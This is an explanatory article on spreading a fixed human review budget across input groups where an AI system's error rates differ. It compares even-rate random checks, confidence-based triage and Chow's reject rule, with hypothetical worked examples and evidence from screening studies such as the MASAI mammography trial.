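# How to spread a fixed human review budget when an AI system's error rate differs between groups

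## The problem: few reviewers and unequal error rates

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced and corrects any errors. Radiologists reread scans that software has marked as normal, moderators recheck posts that a filter has flagged, and programmers read code that a coding agent has written. In most of these settings, people have time to review only a small share of the output, and the system is wrong far more often on some kinds of input than on others. Whoever runs the system has to decide which outputs people will review, and researchers disagree about how to choose them.

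A reviewer is a person who checks an output and may correct it, such as a clerk who compares the software's reading of a form with the form itself. The review budget is the number of outputs reviewers can check in a given period, or the number of minutes they can spend checking. If two clerks can each check 50 forms a day, the budget is 100 forms a day. A group is any identifiable class of inputs or people, such as a language, an age band or a document type, so handwritten forms are one group and typed forms another. A group's error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong before review. If the software misreads 30 of 200 handwritten forms, the rate is 15%. Residual error is the share still wrong after review, which is 5% if the clerks correct 20 of those 30. Worst-group error is the highest error rate, or the highest residual error, of any group. If residual error is 2% for typed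 forms and 5% for handwritten forms, worst-group error after review is 5%.

### Why review is scarce

Content moderation illustrates the volumes involved. TikTok's disclosure under the EU's Digital Services Act says it removed about 104 million uploads for breaking its rules in the first half of 2026. Social Media Today reported that 94.1% of those removals were made automatically, without human review. The company had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. If they had checked every removal, each moderator would have reviewed about 150 a day, including weekends, in addition to any uploads the software had left up.

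Software projects are short of reviewers because writing a code change with an AI agent takes much less effort than reviewing it. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes the effect on Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine that Lamb helps to maintain. Its queue of proposed changes grew from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and one account submitted 12 in under three hours. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar imbalance among more than 100,000 developers. AI coding tools raised the number of code contributions by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%, a gap they attribute to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that extra AI output is a poor substitute for missing human work.

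Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be overseen by people who can detect and address anomalies. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that such rules presuppose reviewers who can scrutinise everything they approve, and that review becomes nominal once the volume persistently exceeds their capacity. Academic peer review is one example. About one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes limiting what comes in for review. But a hospital can hardly turn scans away, and an organisation in that position can only choose what to check.

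A review budget can be too small to cover every wrong answer, whichever answers are reviewed. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 720 answers, half of them wrong, and allowed reviews of only 20% of the answers. That gives 144 reviews for 360 wrong answers, so even a perfect ranking leaves 216 wrong answers unreviewed.

### Why error rates differ between groups

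Speech recognition is a well-documented case. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. In each dataset, it compared the word error rate (roughly the number of wrong, missing or added words per 100 words spoken) for a standard accent with the rate for the accent that fared worst on average. The gap ranged from 9 points (Irish against standard southern British English) to 26 points (Vietnamese against mainstream US English). It narrowed reliably over time in only two datasets, and in one of those it was wider again for the newest systems. One system did 65 points worse on a minority accent than the system released just before it. Waiting for the next model is therefore a poor substitute for review, and a review plan based on last year's error rates may be wrong for this year's system.

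One cause is a lack of training data. *TRIDENT* (2025) describes an experiment on Jamaican Patois in which the largest version of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser had a word error rate of 89% as released, while a smaller version reached 30% after further training on a new collection of Patois recordings. The same researchers fitted a formula to their results, which predicts that each doubling of the training data cuts the error by about 17%. A lack of data probably also explains why almost all of the eight recognisers audited in *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025), which used psychiatric interviews in India, had their lowest error rates in English, higher rates in Hindi and the highest in Kannada. Developers can easily overlook such gaps. Only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations that Metzger and colleagues counted in the systems' technical reports took any account of accent diversity.

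Some inputs are also inherently harder. People in conversation interrupt each other and restart sentences, and the speech recognisers in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) did markedly worse on African medical conversations and parliamentary debates than on speech read aloud. Most had word error rates above 40% on African names, numbers and spoken financial commands. The effects of difficulty and scarce data are hard to separate here, since accuracy fell more sharply between read and conversational speech in African recordings than in Western ones.

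Misleading cues work differently, and more data of the same kind may not fix the errors they cause. Training usually adjusts a model to lower its average error, and any cue that is right for most of the training examples helps lower it. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) uses the standard example of a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background. Most cows in the photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the classifier's average error is low, but it fails on a cow on a beach. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) points out that textures, rare words in a text and habits of clinical practice can mislead a model in the same way.

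*SHORTKIT-ML* lists the chest drain among the documented shortcuts in medicine. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so the drain and the disease tend to appear in the same X-rays. In the tests of *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025), most models recognised a small collapsed lung well when a drain was visible, but no model did better than guessing without one, at least before fine-tuning. Patients without a drain are the ones most likely to be still waiting for treatment. Average accuracy can be very misleading. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), classifiers trained on data with strong misleading cues had high overall accuracy but, in several cases, were right less than 10% of the time on new examples from their worst group.

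The same can happen with a model that matches specialists. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied a chest X-ray model that detected several conditions at least as well as board-certified radiologists. It wrongly labeled women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients as healthy more often than others, and Black women more often still. On a Spanish dataset, the rates of missed findings for women and men differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and by 24.1 points for one of them. The groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms, so two groups can have the same overall error rate but suffer different mistakes.

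Not every way of grouping people reveals a gap in error. In three of the four speech datasets in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026), error was similar for men and women, but in one of those three it differed clearly by accent. Dividing a review budget by gender for that dataset would have missed the difference between accents.

### Confidence, and ways of choosing by it

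A group's error rate doesn't show which of its outputs are wrong. To identify those, most methods start from the system's confidence, which is its own score for how likely an output is to be right. A system that reads forms, for instance, might give a date of birth 93% confidence. Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are right. For example, if 500 dates are each scored at 80%, about 400 should be correct. Scores can be calibrated overall but not within a particular group.

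Selective prediction means letting a model answer only when its confidence passes a threshold and abstain otherwise. If the threshold is 90%, a date scored at 93% is accepted and one scored at 70% goes to a clerk. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers without review, so if 850 of 1,000 dates pass the threshold, coverage is 85%. Coverage does not depend on accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

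A threshold lets the workload vary from day to day, whereas triage keeps it fixed by ranking outputs by a score and sending reviewers only as many of the top ones as they have time for. A moderation team with time for 200 posts, for example, reviews the 200 that score highest for likely harm. Learning to defer means using data on both the model's errors and the reviewer's to train a rule that decides which cases go to the reviewer. Such a rule may leave a blurred scan with the model if the radiologist does even worse on blurred scans. Active learning means choosing which items people label so that the retrained model improves most per label. For instance, a team might label 200 recordings in an accent that is rare in the training data instead of 200 more in a common one.

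### A running example

The following example and its figures are hypothetical. An AI system produces 10,000 outputs a day for two groups, A and B, which could be two languages or two types of document.

| Group | Outputs a day | Error rate | Errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 4% | 360 |
| B | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Both | 10,000 | 5.6% | 560 |

The review budget is 1,000 reviews a day. We assume for now that reviewers correct every error in the outputs they check, and that each review costs the same. The first assumption is optimistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* mentions a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects.

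Most of the errors are in group A, although an output from group B is five times as likely to be wrong. The budget allows more reviews than there are errors, so reviewers could fix all 560 if they knew which outputs were wrong, but they don't.

### What a review budget can be for

Which outputs to check depends on what the organisation wants from the budget. If it wants the fewest errors overall, each review should go where it is most likely to remove a mistake, which may mean neglecting a small group whose mistakes are hard to spot. If it wants the lowest worst-group error, it has to review group B as long as B's residual error is higher, even when reviewing A would remove more mistakes. If it wants to know how often the system fails, it needs to check random outputs from both groups, including ones that look fine, and most of those checks will correct nothing.

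A review can correct an output for the person who depends on it, help estimate how often unreviewed outputs are wrong, or produce a training label, an example with a verified answer from which a later version of the model learns. One review may do all three, but the best output to review is seldom the same for each. Suppose clerks check the 100 least confident readings and find 60 wrong. They have made 60 useful corrections but learned very little about the error rate of the other readings, because they picked the ones that looked most likely to be wrong.

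Park and colleagues separate correction from training because active learning uses human labels to improve a model, whereas they are concerned with the wrong answers that reach users today. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, address measurement, since firms rarely know before deployment how reliability varies between products, customer segments and tasks. In their method, each human label makes an estimate more precise and helps determine where the next label should go.

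There are five main positions on where the checks should go. The simplest is to review every group at the same rate. A second is to review the outputs in which the system has least confidence, and a third is to review the cases that a person improves most, which aren't necessarily the ones most likely to be wrong. A fourth is to guarantee each group a certain standard, even if that means more errors in total. A fifth is to review the cases that are most useful for measuring error or retraining the model. Much of the disagreement is about three questions: whether confidence means the same thing in every group, whether capable reviewers exist for every group, and whether being reviewed helps or burdens the person concerned. For example, a second look at an X-ray may catch a missed disease, but reviewing a benefit claim may make the claimant wait weeks for money they are owed.

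## Reviewing every kind of input at the same rate

The simplest plan is to check the same share of each group's outputs, chosen at random. With 1,000 reviews for 10,000 outputs, reviewers check one output in ten, whatever its language or document type. Similarly, under US rules, a second person must recheck at least 10% of the cervical smears a laboratory has read as negative, in a random selection that includes some patients at higher risk.

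### The case for an even rate

An even rate treats everyone alike, in that each output has the same chance of being checked. The organisation doesn't have to decide which groups deserve more attention, or defend that decision to the people who get less. It also doesn't need data on group membership. A hospital may not record its patients' ethnicity, and recorded phone calls are rarely labelled with the caller's accent. A random sample of all outputs still gives each group roughly its share of the checks, including groups that nobody has thought to define. This holds only on average, so a small group can go unchecked on some days. If a group has 20 outputs a day, a random 10% sample contains none of them on about one day in eight.

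An even 10% rate also has the advantage of catching about a tenth of the errors wherever they are. A more selective plan can go wrong when the system changes. In the running example, suppose the organisation sends all 1,000 reviews to group B because 20% of B's outputs are wrong. A new version of the system then cuts B's error rate to 3% and leaves A's at 4%. The old plan now corrects 30 errors a day, while an even rate would correct 39.

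An even rate doesn't depend on the system's confidence either, so it can catch errors the system makes with high confidence. These may be the most harmful, since users are more likely to double-check a hesitant answer. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three small language models on questions about company accounts, and counted an answer as confident if the model repeated it in all eight further attempts. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong. Wang then ranked all the answers by scores based on the models' outputs, such as a model's own rating of whether its answer was true. Depending on the model and the score, the least confident 20% of answers contained 7% to 25% of the confident errors, while a random 20% would contain about 20% of them.

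However, random checks would have clearly beaten the queue for only one of the three models, and the queues contained 32% to 38% of all errors, confident or not. Wang also trained detectors on the models' internal activity, which put 26% to 40% of the confident errors in the queue. But these detectors need access to the model's internals, and they did worse when Wang applied them to a different set of questions. For an organisation that buys its model from an outside supplier, random checks may be the only practical way to find many of the confident errors.

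### What the arithmetic shows

Suppose a group has error rate e, and reviewers check a random share r of its outputs and correct every error they see. On average they find a share r of the errors, so the group's error rate after review is (1 − r) × e. The factor (1 − r) is the same for every group, so if group B's error rate was five times group A's before review, it is still five times group A's afterwards.

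In the running example, whose figures are invented, a 10% review rate means 900 reviews for A and 100 for B. Reviewers correct 36 errors in A and 20 in B, which leaves residual error rates of 3.6% in A and 18% in B. The difference between the groups shrinks from 16 percentage points to 14.4, so an organisation that reports only the difference could claim progress, although B's error rate is still five times A's. To bring B down to 4% with an even rate, reviewers would have to check 80% of all outputs, or 8,000 a day.

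"Uniform" review can also mean reviewing the same number of items from each group, which gives very different results. The table compares both versions with a plan that spends the whole budget on B.

| Plan | Reviews of A | Reviews of B | Errors corrected | Residual error in A | Residual error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate | 900 | 100 | 56 | 3.6% | 18% |
| Same number | 500 | 500 | 120 | 3.8% | 10% |
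| All for B | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 4% | 0% |

A random check finds an error one time in five in group B and one time in 25 in group A, so each review that the organisation moves from A to B corrects 0.16 more errors on average. Here the plan that is best for B also corrects the most errors overall. Because A is so large, losing all 900 of its reviews raises its residual error by only 0.4 points, though the people in A whose errors would have been caught may still object. The comparison also assumes that reviewers pick outputs at random within each group. If they could use a score to find A's 360 errors, reviews of A might be worth just as much as reviews of B.

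If each group gets the same number of reviews, the result depends on how the groups are drawn, which isn't the case with an even rate. Suppose the organisation splits A into two halves of 4,500 outputs. With three groups sharing the budget equally, B's reviews fall from 500 to 333 and its residual error rises from 10% to 13.3%, even though the outputs haven't changed.

Unchecked outputs have a higher error rate than the group's residual error suggests. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) gives an exact formula for this rate. If the original error rate is e, and reviewers check a share b of the outputs that contains a share R of the errors, the error rate among the unchecked outputs is e × (1 − R) / (1 − b). With random selection, R equals b on average, so the two terms cancel and the rate is still e. In group B, 180 of the 900 unchecked outputs are wrong, which is 20%, the same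 as before review.

An even rate gives everyone the same chance of review beforehand, but one person in ten then gets a checked result and the other nine don't, which weakens the claim that it treats everyone alike. Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues (2008), in *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses*, object to the 10% rule for smears by asking, "why do only 10% of women receive this level of care?"

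Reviewers also miss errors. If they correct only a share d of the errors in the inputs they review, residual error is (1 − r × d) × e. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, rescreening of negative smears has caught only 30% of missed abnormalities, even counting the mildest ones. At that detection rate, reviewing 10% of inputs in the running example would correct about 17 errors a day instead of 56, and leave error rates of 3.9% in A and 19.4% in B. The ratio is still five to one because d is the same for both groups. If reviewers are better at spotting errors in one group, the ratio will change.

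### What happens in practice

Few studies, if any, have measured the error that remained in each group after people checked the same fraction of an AI system's outputs in every group. The claim that an even review rate preserves the ratio of error rates between groups rests on arithmetic and on the assumption that reviewers are equally good at catching errors in every group. The available studies mostly test that assumption, in settings where people reviewed every output.

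The closest example with software output comes from medical dictation. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes at two US health care organisations. Speech recognition software produced a first draft of each note, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcription of the recording. Errors per 100 words fell from 9.1 to 0.4 in discharge summaries, from 7.0 to 0.1 in office notes, and from 5.6 to 0.4 in notes on operations.

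Every note got the same two rounds of review, but the ratios between the error rates changed. Discharge summaries began with about 1.6 times the error rate of operation notes and ended with almost the same rate. Compared with office notes, their error rate rose from 1.3 times as high to about 2.6 times. Review removed 98% of the errors in office notes and 94% in operation notes, and when so few errors remain, a small difference in what reviewers catch has a large effect on the ratio. At a 10% rate, the same difference would hardly show. Across all the notes, errors that could affect a patient's care fell from 468 to 21, too few to compare the types of note.

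Breast screening offers a larger sample, although the first reader is a person. In *Screening mammography*, von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018) studied 54,808 women in the Copenhagen region. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third if necessary. Dense breast tissue makes tumours harder to see, so the researchers grouped the women by density. They counted a cancer as missed if screening had not flagged it and doctors diagnosed it within two years. If only the second reader had caught a cancer, they counted it as a miss for the first.

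| Breast density | Women | Missed cancers per 1,000, first reader | Missed cancers per 1,000, both readers | False alarms per 1,000, first reader | False alarms per 1,000, both readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 15,587 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 13.7 | 13.0 |
| Second | 21,673 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 34.1 | 28.0 |
| Third | 14,787 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 35.6 | 28.0 |
| Highest | 2,761 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 29.7 | 23.9 |

The second reading cut missed cancers by about a fifth in each of the three less dense groups, but only from 20 to 19 in the densest. The densest group's rate of missed cancers therefore rose from 3.6 to 4.3 times that of the least dense group, though with only 36 cancers in the densest group, this could easily be due to chance. The same extra reading narrowed the gap in false alarms, with the densest group's rate falling from 2.2 to 1.8 times that of the least dense group.

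Cervical smear laboratories have tried partial review, again of human readings. *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review* (Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues, 2008) compared three kinds of check on 6,135 smears over a year. Full review of a random 10% of the negative smears found 7 missed cases, and review of negative smears from patients with clinical risk factors found 32. A quick look at every smear before the normal reading found 132. A perfect review of a random tenth would have been expected to find at least 13 of those 132. The quick look took twice as long as the 10% review, so it found about nine times as many missed cases per hour. However, about a third of the abnormalities it flagged were not real.

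Taking a quick look at every smear is also a way of reviewing at an even rate. An organisation that budgets review in minutes can give everyone a short check instead of giving a few people a thorough one. By 1999, according to *Technological advances*, all laboratories in Wales were taking a rapid second look at every slide that the first reader had called normal, and at least two of them mixed in known positive slides to test the reviewers.

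Utagawa and colleagues' study of a São Paulo laboratory provides a rare breakdown of partial review by group, in this case by how staff had prepared the smear. A nominal 10% review covered 370 of 3,067 negative smears. Reviewers found 22 abnormal smears among 198 liquid-based samples and none among 172 conventional ones. A 60-second check of all 3,067 found 62 abnormal liquid-based samples and 15 abnormal conventional ones. On its own, the 10% review would have left all 15 uncorrected. But the 10% review was slower and found more than twice as many abnormalities per smear, so a quick check of everything can miss abnormalities too.

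Treating every group alike can also make results worse for one of them. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) used human answers to work out a single correction for AI-simulated answers to a US health survey, and applied it to everyone. Bias fell in six of seven subgroups, including by 37% for Mexican Americans, but rose by 58% for women. A reviewer is less likely to make a whole group worse off, because reviewers correct one output at a time, while the study adjusted averages.

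### When an even rate is the right choice

An even rate makes sense when groups have similar error rates, because moving reviews between them then gains little. Suppose the running example still had 560 errors a day, but with error rates of 5.5% in A and 6.5% in B. An even rate would again correct 56 errors. Sending every review to B would correct 65, a gain of only 9, compared with 144 at the original error rates. It would also leave all 495 of A's errors uncorrected.

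Equal shares can work well even when groups differ, if the aim is to estimate something. Ye and colleagues measured how much of the variation in people's survey answers AI predictions left unexplained, and found a tenfold range across 68 questions. Yet their adaptive method needed at most 4.5% fewer human labels than an equal split across questions to reach the same accuracy, though the saving reached 22.7% in simulations. One reason is that the ideal number of labels rises only with the square root of the unexplained variation, so a question with ten times as much needs about three times as many labels. Differences between groups matter more when the aim is to correct errors, because the same number of random checks finds five times as many errors in a group with five times the error rate.

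An even rate is also the right choice when the organisation has no usable signal of where the errors are. Unreliable confidence scores alone do not meet this condition, because group membership is also a signal. In the running example, using group membership alone raises the number of corrections from 56 to 200. The condition does hold when a system is newly launched and nobody has measured its error rates, or when the organisation cannot tell which group an output belongs to. Random checks can then also serve as a first measurement, provided that someone can judge the outputs of every group.

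Reviewing every input at the same rate can waste a lot of work when there is a good signal of risk. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI software scored each mammogram for risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how scans with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women this way, against 5.0 with standard reading, while doing 44% less reading. Part of the gain may have come from the software's advice to the radiologists as they read, rather than from how it divided their time.

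## Sending the least confident outputs to people

An organisation can use the system's confidence scores to send reviewers the outputs most likely to be wrong. This can be more precise than choosing by group, because reviewers can check the doubtful outputs in group A and skip the safe ones in group B. The organisation still has to decide how doubtful an output must be before someone checks it.

### When a review is worth its cost

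In 1970 Chow published a rule for when an automatic classifier should abstain and hand a case over, which compares the cost of a check with the harm it is likely to prevent. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, and count the harm of one error as 1. The average harm from leaving the output alone is then p. If the reviewer always finds the right answer, the only cost of a review is the reviewer's time, c, measured in the same units. A review is therefore worthwhile when p is greater than c. For example, if a wrong date of birth costs an office £20 to put right later and a check costs £2, then c is 0.1. A clerk should therefore check every date that has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, which is a confidence threshold of 90%.

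*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states the rule in a general form: the classifier abstains if the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a short proof. The overall expected loss is an average over all inputs, and the decision about one input doesn't change the loss on another, so the overall loss is lowest when the organisation chooses the option with the lower expected loss for each input. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that the loss from a review must also be smaller than the loss from an error, because otherwise it would always be better to let the system answer.

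Real reviewers make mistakes. If an output still has a chance h of being wrong after review, the expected loss from reviewing it is h + c, so review is worthwhile only when p is greater than h + c. If h is 3%, the office's threshold rises from 10% to 13%. When p is below h, review does harm even if c is zero, because the reviewer would introduce more errors than they removed. Some reviewers may instead catch a fixed share d of the errors and never spoil a correct output. A review then removes d × p errors on average, and the threshold is c / d, which would be 20% for clerks who catch half of the wrong dates.

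The rule doesn't require an exact probability for every case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with a c of 0.2. The system should answer "yes" if the chance of "yes" is above 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%.

### From a cost to a fixed budget

Few organisations can put a figure on c, but most know how many reviews their staff can do. The plan that leaves the fewest errors is to rank the outputs by their chance of error and review from the top until the budget runs out. Each review removes p − h errors on average, so if h is the same for every output, reviewing one with a 30% chance of error instead of one with a 10% chance removes another 0.2 errors on average. No such swap can help once every reviewed output is at least as likely to be wrong as every unreviewed one. The value of h doesn't affect the order,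 but reviewers should stop early if p falls to h.

This is still Chow's rule, but the budget now determines c. If the last output that fits has a 15% chance of error and h is 3%, the plan selects the same outputs as Chow's rule would with a c of 12%. One more review would remove about 0.12 errors, which is worth £2.40 to an office that loses £20 on each error. If a check costs £2, the office should pay for more clerk time. The value of one more review changes from day to day, since the same 100 reviews cover outputs that are less likely to be wrong when most of the forms are easy to read.

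Researchers call the fixed-budget version the bounded-coverage model. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) defines its aim as maximising accuracy among accepted outputs while meeting a minimum coverage, the share of outputs accepted without review. With 1,000 reviews for 10,000 outputs, coverage has to be at least 90%. The bounded-improvement model instead maximises coverage while keeping the error rate among accepted outputs below a set limit. It suits an organisation that can bring in more reviewers when the work is hard.

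In the running example, suppose each group's confidence scores are calibrated and take only two values. These figures are also invented.

| Outputs | Number a day | Chance of error | Errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, low confidence | 600 | 40% | 240 |
| A, high confidence | 8,400 | 1.4% | 120 |
| B, low confidence | 400 | 40% | 160 |
| B, high confidence | 600 | 6.7% | 40 |

Reviewers check the 1,000 low-confidence outputs and correct 400 errors, compared with 200 when they review only group B and 56 when they review both groups at the same rate. Residual error falls to 1.3% in A and 4% in B. Group B produces 10% of the outputs but receives 40% of the reviews, even though the ranking doesn't use group membership. B's residual error rate is three times A's, down from five times before review.

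### What the ranking assumes

Reviewing the least confident outputs first leaves the fewest errors only if the scores are calibrated, every error does equal harm, every review costs the same, and reviewers are equally good at every kind of case.

With a fixed budget, calibration matters because it puts the outputs in the right order. A system that overstates its confidence equally everywhere can still rank outputs correctly. If the scores are too high in only one group, that group's errors move down the queue, and reviewers may never see the confident errors of the group that fares worst. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which is seldom available in real problems. The paper cites Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performed poorly when the estimates were well off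 and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* goes further and calls the rule inappropriate whenever the scores are estimated from data. That would rule out nearly every AI system, but a score with modest errors can still produce a far better queue than chance.

Differences in harm and review time are easier to handle, at least in theory. If an error does harm w and a review takes t minutes, reviewers should rank outputs by w × (p − h) / t. Suppose a handwritten letter has a 40% chance of error and takes ten minutes to check, while a typed form has a 10% chance and takes two. With perfect reviewers and equal harm, the form comes first, because checking it removes an average of 0.05 errors a minute, compared with 0.04 for the letter. Ranking by confidence alone would put the letter first.

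*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies a setting where one model passes cases to a second. Ranking cases by the first model's confidence works if the second model is equally likely to be wrong on every case, but can fail otherwise. The same applies to human reviewers, whose skill also varies with the kind of case. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) notes that handing over a case is useful only if the expert does better on it than the model.

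### Accuracy and coverage

An accuracy-coverage curve shows how well a score works at every review budget. To draw one, researchers rank the outputs from most to least confident, accept the top 10%, then the top 20% and so on, and plot the share of accepted outputs that are right against the share accepted, which is the coverage. At 100% coverage, people review nothing and the curve shows the system's accuracy, which is 94.4% in the running example. If the score is no better than chance, the curve is flat at that level. A perfect score ranks every wrong output last, so accuracy reaches 100% once reviewers take the bottom 5.6%.

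*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) defines the selective classification gap as the distance between a real curve and the perfect one. In the running example, 160 of the 9,000 unreviewed outputs are wrong at 90% coverage, so their accuracy is 98.2% and the gap is 1.8 percentage points. Some researchers plot the error rate instead and summarise the curve by the area under it. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) rescales this area so that 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 a random one. A single number makes scores easy to compare, but two curves can cross, so an organisation that can review 10% of its outputs should compare the curves at 90% coverage.

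Most curves flatten as the budget grows. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains this with Chow's result that the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejected cases depends on the threshold. When reviewers lower the threshold from 20% to 19%, about one in five of the added cases is wrong, so each review removes about 0.2 errors from the unreviewed pile. Reviewing cases further down the list removes fewer. In the running example, the first 1,000 reviews correct 400 errors and a second 1,000 would correct about 46.

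A curve for all outputs can hide differences between groups. At 90% overall coverage in the running example, the system answers 93% of A's inputs without review but only 60% of B's. Among these unreviewed outputs, 1.4% are wrong in A and 6.7% in B, so an unreviewed output is still more than four times as likely to be wrong in B as in A.

### Results for language models

For language models, the benefit of ranking by confidence varies greatly with the signal. In Wang's tests, the least confident 20% of answers contained at most a quarter of the confident errors. Wang also tried splitting the budget between answers that looked uncertain and answers that a detector inside the model had flagged. At a 20% budget, this caught between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more errors, which could be chance. For one of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B, the split queue contained only 16% of the confident errors,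 against 26% for the detector alone, because most of the budget went to answers that looked uncertain.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found a strong signal of which items were wrong, although the items were verdicts calculated from people's ratings rather than model outputs. People compared pairs of language model responses on four criteria, and a simple rule combined each person's ratings into a verdict on which response was better. The researchers counted a verdict as wrong if it contradicted the same person's overall choice. They queued the close calls, where two criteria favoured one response, one favoured the other and the fourth was a tie. These made up 8.3% of 26,710 verdicts but contained 263 of the 487 errors, or 54%. A random queue of that size would have contained about 41. The study measured only how many errors reached the queue, so reviewers might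 have corrected fewer.

A review queue can be useful without a numerical score. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which covers errors in two collections of English sentences translated into logical formulas, sorted the formulas by a language model judge's verdict. Formulas the judge had accepted were the most reliable, so people left them until last. People always reviewed cases where the judge's output was unreadable, since there was no verdict to go on. Accuracy rose fastest over the first tiers of the queue.

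### The MASAI trial

The best real-world test of giving some cases more human review than others is MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in European screening. In the other group, AI software gave each examination a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software's makers had intended each score to cover about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% scored 10. In both groups, radiologists could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two of them decided together.

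The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that a programme misses fewer. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts. In the table, sensitivity is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

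| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists for all |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

At least one radiologist read every scan, so the number of readings could fall by at most about 50%, and it fell by 44%. The researchers aimed to show that the interval cancer rate would be no more than 20% higher than with double reading. It was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its aim but did not show that the AI procedure reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute difference of 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women,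 with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the difference. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced only after two years, or never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues raise this last possibility for some early cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, but the numbers were small, and most of the extra cancers were invasive.

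A cancer-risk score is not the same as confidence. A high score would mean the software's answer was doubtful if it declared every scan clear, but in MASAI a radiologist read every scan. A second reading then helps most where the first radiologist is likely to be wrong, which depends on how hard a tumour is to see as well as on how likely it is to be there. In the Norwegian comparison *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found received a score of 10 from the software version used in MASAI, compared with only 45.0% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those missed cancers would have gone to a single reader.

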